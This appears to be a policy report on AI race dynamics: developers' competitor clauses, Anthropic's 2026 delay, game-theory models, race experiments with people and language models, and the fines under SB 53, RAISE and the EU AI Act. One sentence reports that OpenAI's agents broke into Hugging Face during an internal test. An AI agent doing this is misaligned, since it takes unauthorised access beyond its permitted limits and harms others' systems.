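Some companies have said that their safety commitments may depend on what their competitors do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its policy at the time that, in a similar situation, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

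In February 2026, Anthropic went further and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Thomas quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had loosened a smaller promise before. In 2023 it said it would define the fourth of its AI safety levels, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it had a model at the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections but without the detailed tests for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later added that it had defined the fourth level's capability thresholds.

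A developer in an assurance game would want a clause about competitors, because it prefers to hold back only if its rivals do. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma might write the same clause even though it intends to race whatever happens, because blaming a rival sounds better than admitting that. Anthropic also gave a reason in its footnote that fits neither game very well. It argued that if a competitor has already created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards. A company that cared only about preventing harm could accept that argument.

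Anthropic's removal of the pledge doesn't show which game developers are in, either. In both games, a developer does better to race if its rival races, so promising to pause alone is unwise. Anthropic revealed that it expected others to race, but not what it would do if they stopped.

A clause would be better evidence if it also required a company to restore its safeguards once its rivals matched them, and if an outsider decided when that had happened. The published clauses leave that decision to the company. Their most useful part is OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any change publicly, because competitors would at least know about it.

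Whatever the motive, such clauses make restraint fragile, because if one company relaxes its safeguards, the others are allowed to follow. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that standards could weaken across the industry when companies measure their own risk against their competitors'.

### Restraint in 2026

Anthropic delayed a training run nine months after dropping its pledge. OpenAI had already paused training in September and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic's delay is the more interesting test of voluntary pacing because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

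Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects during the delay. It has also held back the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which reports that Amodei called the resulting delays "costly" but gave no figure.

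Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, gives several reasons not to make too much of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October, so the announcement was partly old news. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement, which makes the 15.9% rise even weaker evidence that investors approved of the delay.

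The blog's writer still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk under securities law. This complicates the case against binding law, since the best outside reason to believe in a voluntary delay depends on such a law.

Six weeks also looks shorter given how fast the work is moving. According to the Associated Press, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company stopped all progress for six weeks and kept that pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still achieve as much as in about 92 weeks at the old pace.

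Amodei's 14-day wait before using a new model to build its successor is harder to judge, because it began only with the November announcement. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. None of these reports mentions a rival that matched either the wait or the delay.

Anthropic made an earlier and possibly larger sacrifice. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic was holding back a finished model just after it dropped its pledge to pause.

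Competitors were quicker to follow on embedded evaluators. Within a day, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. By 15 October, six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits.

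Anthropic and OpenAI took a substantial step by letting outside evaluators in, but they did so reluctantly. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. thezvi praises the companies for this step but thinks that neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

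Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the arrangement itself. Amodei compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks, but Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires it. He expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the company they evaluate, and well-paid ones to depend on the company's backers.

The White House accord of 29 September reached the most companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. One of them had stayed out of both the Forum and the employees' letter. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies committed to these steps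 whether or not the law required them, and added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to monitor compliance. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could both comply even if one hired a much stricter auditor than the other, and neither would learn much about the other's precautions.

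The accord also puts developers at little competitive disadvantage, because it requires them to pay for staff and auditors but not to slow down. Its first deadline, for hiring the auditor, is 31 December, so it is too early to say which developers have complied. So far, developers have been more willing to copy one another's commitments to be inspected than commitments to wait.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

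Chemical companies have a much longer record of voluntary coordination. In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared public anger and strict new laws, and launched the Responsible Care programme at the end of the decade. Every member of their trade association had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, worker safety and transport. The association had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

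Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the federal government. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity, then compared each facility's total with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same industry.

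Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and after the programme began, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. Membership seems to have given some companies a reputation for being careful without much of the expense. In a race to the top, customers and recruits have to be able to tell careful companies from careless ones, which is harder when both can belong to the same programme.

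Later research found a similar result for pollution but a much better one for accidents. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership reduced accidents by more than half.

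A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and damages the whole industry's reputation, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. By the same reasoning, AI developers need little outside pressure to protect their models from theft, but more to give up a lead over competitors for the benefit of people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

In the 2000s, the association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, so a company's own word was no longer enough to keep its membership. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their finding is not evidence against the certified programme. But the auditors check that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, and a company can pass while its emissions rise.

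The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire will have a similar job, since the accord asks them to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A chemical company that refused certification could at least lose its membership in the association, whereas an AI developer that fails its audit under the accord risks bad publicity but no fine or order to stop.

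## Whether developers would hold back if their rivals did: models and experiments

A promise with no fine for breaking it may still work if each developer wants to keep it as long as the others do. Whether developers do want this is the first point on which supporters and critics of regulation disagree. If developers would hold back once they were sure their rivals would, a rule mainly has to assure them that their rivals will. If they would race even against a rival that held back, the rule has to outweigh what they gain by racing. The two games in the first section use invented payoffs, so they can't show which is true. Researchers have tried to learn more by deriving the payoffs from assumptions about competition and danger, and by watching people and language models play a simplified race.

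### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

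A team that wins without a disaster gets 1. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1, so losing is worth nothing to either team. If the leader chooses full safety, the runner-up will choose a safety level just under 0.8 and win. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, at which point the runner-up would have to abandon safety altogether to win. The leader then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken,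 and at an enmity of 0.2 or below it can choose full safety. So in this model a team holds back behind a careful leader only if it minds losing less than it minds the extra danger of overtaking.

The table shows the average chance of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
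| Enmity 0.5, everybody knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everybody knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

In *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger, most of all when taking risks matters more than skill. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead, skill would count for more, and the 50% in the table would fall to zero.

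Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that, in their model, the danger also rises when teams know how close their rivals are. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front, and the leader has to guard against being overtaken.

A rule could reduce enmity by making the winner share its profits, as under a windfall clause. It could also limit the number of teams, though that would raise the worries about protecting incumbents. But the model is of little use for studying assurance, because each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do.

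### A leader that waits

Real developers can watch a rival slow down and then decide what to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, released twelve days after Amodei's September essay. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at its own steady speed, slower than racing.

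A disaster is possible only when the frontier is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The risk may grow as the frontier gets farther above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up. If the frontier is a year of full-speed work above the threshold and safety advances at half that speed, catching up takes two years.

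A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, but if both advance together, both earn more. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing forever with a strategy they call pacing:

- **The firm behind** races until it catches up.
- **The firm ahead** chooses a distance above the threshold, races to it, and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The best distance may be zero, in which case it stops racing at once.
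- **Two firms that are level** advance along the threshold together at the speed of safety. If they are a little above it they pause, and if they are far above it they race.

A leader may have reason to let its rival catch up, because an equal share of a business that survives can be worth more than first place in one that could end at any time.

Whether both firms would stick to pacing depends on the size of the risk. For example, suppose racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10%, safety advances at half the racing speed, and the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster. A firm that slows to half speed while its rival races loses 10 points of growth. These two figures are the boundaries between the model's three regions.

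| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the firms prefer | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing together | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Pacing together | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing together | Pacing, since a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does |

In the middle region, the firms are in an assurance game. The model does not determine which outcome they reach, so a rule could help just by giving them the same expectation.

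In the lowest region, neither of the first section's games applies, because the firms don't want mutual restraint. A yearly risk of 4% adds up to about one chance in three over a decade, but these firms would still race because they count only their own lost profits. Assurance that their rivals would hold back wouldn't help, and only a rule that changed their payoffs would slow them. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would race less if they cared about the harm to others.

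A leader that can change its mind can lose little by trying restraint. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, set in the middle region, a firm slightly ahead of its rival earns 0.3448 by racing, measured against its initial rate of profit. If it slows down and the rival catches up and keeps racing, it earns 0.3396, or 1.5% less. If the rival instead catches up and then paces alongside it, it earns about 0.370, or 7% more. If those were the only two outcomes, the leader should slow down if it saw at least a 17% chance that its rival would join in. The assurance game in the first section required a 75% chance, because a developer there could not take back its choice.

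### What a rule could add

A government could influence several of the conditions that favour pacing, including how fast safety advances. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed in the example, the boundaries would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%, so firms would pace at lower levels of risk. But if the risk grows steadily with distance, firms could still race even if safety research nearly kept up with racing.

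Greater danger also favours pacing, and the threat of a shutdown could have the same effect on the firms' calculations. If the risk of disaster is 4% a year, and there is a further 3% chance each year that the authorities would close both firms while the frontier was above the threshold, the firms face a total risk of 7% a year. That moves them from the lowest region to the middle one.

Patient firms are also more willing to hold back if their rivals do, at least when the risk grows as the race goes on, because they give more weight to later dangers. A law might therefore help if it gave managers a reason for holding back that they could offer impatient investors.

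If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety would take too long and the danger would continue in the meantime. Regulators who act late may therefore have to force a pause that the firms would have accepted earlier.

The last condition is that each firm can see what the other is doing. In an extension of the model, a firm's new AI models stay hidden for a fixed time before release, so it can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't undo. The table gives the longest delay at which pacing can last in the example, if firms discount future profits at 15% a year.

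| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay before rivals see a new model |
|---|---|
| 5.2% | About five months |
| 6% | About two years |
| 8% | About eight years |

A longer delay puts the firms in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by racing in secret. A delay of several months is realistic, since Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could shorten the delay. This would work only if rivals quickly learned what the evaluators see. A company can invite evaluators, and a law could place them in a company that refuses. The extension probably understates the value of embedding evaluators because it treats hidden models as harmless until release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

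Transparency raises the danger in Armstrong's 2013 model because teams learn how they compare with their rivals and then make a single choice. It lowers the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can punish a rival that speeds up.

### Trust, and prizes for being first

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can never start again. If firms can observe each other clearly, one may still stop, because it knows that its rival will notice and can stop too. If their observations are very noisy, the rival may notice too late, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

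In this model, trust is each firm's confidence that its rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Inspections could help each firm see what its rival is doing, but they may not convince it that the rival is rational.

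*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. If the winner of the race gains a large enough advantage, players race however terrible the catastrophe would be. Suppose a rival is certain to deploy a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every developer loses 1,000 points. A developer then expects to lose 100 points whether it deploys the same kind of system first or lets the rival do so. Only the prize for being first affects its decision, and this would be true even if the catastrophe were ten times worse.

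The models differ mainly in how much a lead is worth. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down makes the world safer and can still earn good profits after its rival catches up. In the preemption model, coming second is much worse, and one player's restraint may not prevent the disaster.

The AI industry has so far looked more like the first case, since American developers are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart, and several earn large revenues. That could change if AI systems begin to build their successors, because a short lead might then become permanent. Developers that would hold back today if assured that their rivals would too might by then need the threat of a heavy penalty. Amodei's proposed waiting period would make that less likely.

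### People in the race

All of these models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a game that builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019). In that model, safe development is slower and costs more, but a developer that skips precautions risks only its own success.

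They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against another participant. In every round, both chose a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, or an unsafe one, which advanced them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Every round also paid points:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
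| **Participant plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Participant plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The participant who had advanced farther by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and if the two tied, each got 50. But a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of their moves that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

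From the second round on, 56% of moves were unsafe in both the group with a 60% maximum and the group with a 90% maximum, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, 64% of moves were unsafe. People's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their moves.

The prize may explain much of this. In a nine-round race, two people who always play safe earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that person wins outright by half a step. Even at the 90% maximum risk, one unsafe move carries only one-ninth of that risk, a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99 points. In this game, a calculating player who is assured that the rival will play safe therefore does better by making one unsafe move than by holding back.

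Participants still responded somewhat to their rivals. Among those who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that their predictions had failed. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

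The effect of falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both participants had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about 34%, enough to move a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and not significant if each person's first move is excluded. When a participant had just played unsafe and the rival safe, the pattern reversed, and those farther ahead were somewhat more likely to play unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, the study found no clear effect of falling behind.

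Some participants were apparently more careful when their rival was careful, which gives some support to the idea that restraint can spread. But their situation differed from that of companies, most importantly because an unsafe player endangered nobody else. The experiment therefore lacked the motive that makes firms hold back in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a disaster would ruin both of them. The participants also couldn't talk, make agreements or submit to inspection, and the race lasted only minutes. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their findings about rivals' moves and race position are associations, not proof of cause and effect.

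### Language models in the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race, with the same steps, payoffs and ending rules. They compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of moves that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
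| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but it played differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, with 48% of the total predictive weight, compared with only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was the closest to people on this measure, at 51%, though it played much more safely.

Most of the models also played far more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and humans' races fell into all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into two, both of which began with a safe move by each side.

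The experiments also included races with three, four and five players, where the 2013 model would predict more danger as the number of players grows. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the prediction.

These results are even weaker evidence about companies than those from human participants. A model's choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the executive it was playing. Describing the executive as most rather than least tolerant of risk raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the human participants, actual tolerance for risk made almost no difference.

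It is also doubtful that every model understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These differences between models would matter directly if companies let models decide how fast to develop AI, but for now people make those decisions.

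### After a rival slows down

Better evidence would come from what a developer does after a close rival verifiably slows down. Anthropic's six-week delay is only a partial test, because outsiders can't confirm the original date and rivals may not see such a short delay as a real concession.

A better test would need evaluators inside at least two companies. They could record each company's planned training dates, computing budgets and safety staffing before either slowed down, then report what changed. One company could also promise to wait a fixed time if a named rival did, and an outside evaluator could decide whether the rival had waited.

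How to interpret the results would depend on which company was ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the firm behind is supposed to keep racing until it catches up. So if Anthropic paused while ahead and OpenAI carried on at full speed, that would not show that OpenAI rejected restraint. OpenAI's behavior after catching up would be more informative. If it then slowed down too, and did so more than once, the companies would look like players in an assurance game.

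If OpenAI kept racing, there would be at least two possible explanations. It might be in a prisoner's dilemma, or it might think the danger was too small to justify slowing down. Its response to a strict, enforceable rule that also covered its rivals could help distinguish between them, since it would have reason to support the rule in the first case and oppose it in the second.

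## How strong and how checkable a rule has to be

No American law yet tests whether a strong, checkable rule can help AI developers coordinate, because the frontier AI laws that states have passed carry small fines and let regulators see little of what happens inside the companies. A weak rule that is hard to check may add to a developer's costs without changing how fast the developer works. It can even make AI products less safe if one company relies on the rule to make another do the safety work.

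### How a weak requirement can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that share the revenue from an AI product. A generalist, such as OpenAI, makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, such as a company that sells software to hospitals, then adapts it. Both can spend money on safety and on performance. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the generalist's model, for the finished product, or for both. Weak regulation here means a low minimum, because the penalties are strict enough that each company either complies or leaves the market.

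Their basic example is easiest to follow with safety alone. On a convenient scale, each point of safety adds $1 to revenue, which the companies split equally. A company that adds *s* points pays *s*²/100 dollars, so 10 points cost $1 and 50 points cost $25. Without a rule, each company adds safety until the next point costs more than the 50 cents it earns it. Both stop at 25 points, so the finished product has 50 points.

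Now suppose the law requires the finished product to have at least 40 points, fewer than the 50 it already has. The generalist can then stop spending on safety, because the specialist will have to supply all 40 points by itself.

| Requirement | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 | $18.75 |
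| Finished product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 | $4 |
| Generalist's model must reach 40 | 40 | 25 | 65 | $16.50 | $26.25 |
| Generalist's model must reach 50 and finished product 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 | $25 |

Any requirement between 37.5 and 50 points that applies only to the finished product has this effect. Below 37.5, the generalist earns more by contributing as before. Above 50, the product becomes safer than without a rule, but the specialist pays for the improvement and may eventually give up.

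The last row shows the outcome that supporters of regulation hope for, in which safety doubles and both companies earn more. The companies could not have achieved this through an informal agreement, because once the generalist had added 50 points, the specialist would add only 25 and earn $31.25 instead of $25. That would leave the generalist with $12.50, so, anticipating this, it would not add the 50 points. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two requirements solve it by making each company's contribution certain.

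Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the companies in a game of this type would invest in both safety and performance without a rule, some weak requirement backfires. In almost 50,000 simulated games that let the companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue, some requirements still backfired under each of three bargaining rules. The proof that a pair of requirements can benefit both companies covers slightly fewer cases. The result may not hold if safety work already makes better performance much cheaper, since the companies then get most of the incentive they need from the market.

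The two companies in this model are supplier and customer, not rivals, so we can't conclude from it that OpenAI would relax if the law covered only Anthropic. But it is a reason to check who could do less on safety because of a rule. Most frontier AI laws apply to the companies that train the models, and Laufer and colleagues find no backfiring when a rule targets only the generalist. Their regulator can also measure safety exactly, which real regulators can't do.

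### Punishing the wrong race

A rule can also be too strict. Han, who co-wrote the previous section's study with human participants, and colleagues have examined this using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better. They started with the race in *To regulate or not*.

In a simplified version, two developers compete for a prize worth 1, which they split if they tie. A developer that skips precautions finishes sooner, which raises the prize to 1.5, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. A developer that takes precautions gets nothing against one that skips them.

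| Chance that recklessness ends in disaster | Both careful, each gets | Both reckless, each gets | Reckless against a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

When the danger is 20%, both developers do better if both are reckless. At 50%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 90%, being careful benefits a developer so much when its rival is also careful that developers who copy successful strategies tend to become careful without a law. If recklessness multiplies the value of the prize by *s*, regulation is needed when the danger is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 33% to 78% in this example.

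Suppose a regulator now imposes an expected fine of 0.8 on every reckless developer. Both developers become careful whether the danger is 50% or 20%. Their payoffs rise from 0.375 to 0.5 in the first case but fall from 0.6 to 0.5 in the second. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) calls the second case over-regulation and points out that regulators seldom have enough data to estimate the danger of a new technology.

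Han and colleagues suggest punishing only developers that break a safety commitment they made voluntarily. If an agreement takes effect only when both developers sign, they would sign when the danger is 50%, because they do better if both are careful than if they race. They wouldn't sign when the danger is 20%, so nobody would fine them for going faster. In the evolutionary model, such sanctions greatly reduce unsafe behaviour where it is harmful without suppressing useful innovation.

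This solution depends on developers knowing the danger and bearing it themselves. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), an earlier paper on sanctions and rewards in the same race, assumes that the risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everybody. In the 20% case, taking care lowers each developer's payoff by 0.1 and avoids a 20% chance of disaster. If outsiders are also at risk, care is therefore worthwhile when a disaster would do them more than 0.5 of harm, which is half the value of the prize. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could easily do more harm than that. If two developers agreed to be reckless, a rule requiring care would then be over-regulation only from their own point of view.

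### What current laws require

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, was the first American statute aimed at frontier AI. It covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some urgent cases.

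The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a company can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a statement the law forbids, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The law does not let the state stop a company from training or releasing a model.

Legislators had considered stronger versions of SB 53. Amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits. Under that bill, a first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%, according to Future of Privacy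 Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines ten times as large. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in 2026.

The EU's AI Act is much stricter on paper. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can have it restricted or withdrawn from the European market. Since August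 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

### A fine against a four-week lead

To discourage racing, the expected penalty has to exceed what a developer gains by it. Suppose a developer earns $52 billion a year, or $1 billion a week. It skips legally required tests and releases a new model four weeks before its rival. If the lead raises its revenue by 10% during those weeks, it gains $400 million, ignoring costs. Suppose also that the computing power used to train the model cost $2 billion.

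| Law | Largest fine for one violation | Chance of punishment that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $200 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), later violation | $600 million | 67% |
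| EU AI Act | $1.56 billion | 26% |

California could charge a company with several violations, but it would need 400 of them to cancel the whole gain. The EU's fine looks large enough here, though that depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. If the developer kept its extra customers for a year, it would gain $5.2 billion, and even the EU's maximum fine would be too small.

A $1 million fine can still be enough to enforce a duty that is cheap to carry out. If filing a report costs $100,000 and a company that fails to file has a 20% chance of paying the full fine, the expected penalty is $200,000, so filing is cheaper. SB 53 mostly imposes cheap duties like this, so its fines are better suited to making developers disclose information than to making them slow down. But a developer hiding a serious accident might lose far more than $100,000 by reporting it.

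The example also leaves out lawsuits, angry customers and the chance that staff resign. These may matter more to a large developer than any state fine. But a rival trying to judge whether the developer will hold back can't easily quantify them.

### Holding a company to its own policy

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own framework, so the law resembles the voluntary commitments in Han's model, except that every large developer has to commit to something. A developer that never promised to pause can't be fined under SB 53 for continuing development. The EU law, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks, regardless of what the developers have promised in their own policies.

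Enforcing a company's own policy can still reassure its rivals. If Anthropic's framework said the company would not use a new model internally until it passed a particular test, OpenAI would know what to expect. OpenAI would also know that Anthropic's employees could report a breach to the state with some legal protection. Anthropic could lawfully change this policy, but SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

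OpenAI would therefore find out within a month. In Fudenberg and Koh's examples, restraint could survive delays of five months or more, so a delay of one month may be short enough, provided the original promise was clear. Stelling and colleagues found that many promises are not clear.

Legislators could fix this without choosing the safeguards, by requiring each developer to state in its framework a test, a threshold and what it will do if a model crosses that threshold. Developers would still differ in how much risk they accepted, but each could tell when another had broken its commitment.

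### What a check has to catch

Suppose a developer in the first section's assurance game thinks its rival is 60% likely to be holding back, but needs to be 75% confident of this to hold back itself. An independent evaluator inspects the rival. The evaluator always clears companies that are holding back, but also wrongly clears 30% of those that are racing.

Out of 100 such rivals, the 60 that were holding back would all pass, and so would 12 of the 40 that were racing. A rival that passes therefore has an 83% chance (60 out of 72) of holding back, and the developer can hold back as well. If the evaluator missed 60% of racing companies instead, the chance would be 71% (60 out of 84), and the developer would race. In this example, the evaluator has to catch at least half of the companies that race. The check works without any fine, as long as the developer learns the result.

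In a prisoner's dilemma, there also has to be a fine, which can be smaller if violations are more likely to be caught. To cancel the $400 million gain from a four-week lead, the fine has to be over $444 million if the authorities catch 90% of violations, over $800 million if they catch 50%, and over $10 billion if they catch 4%. An annual inspection that could only detect what was happening that day would have about a 4% chance of catching a violation that lasted two weeks.

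### Reports, audits and evaluators

The main ways of checking on a developer see different things.

| Check | What it can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Accidents that the developer notices and reports | Hidden accidents, and a faster pace that has not yet caused one |
| Periodic audit | Test records, documents and whether staff follow procedures | Whatever happens between visits and leaves no record |
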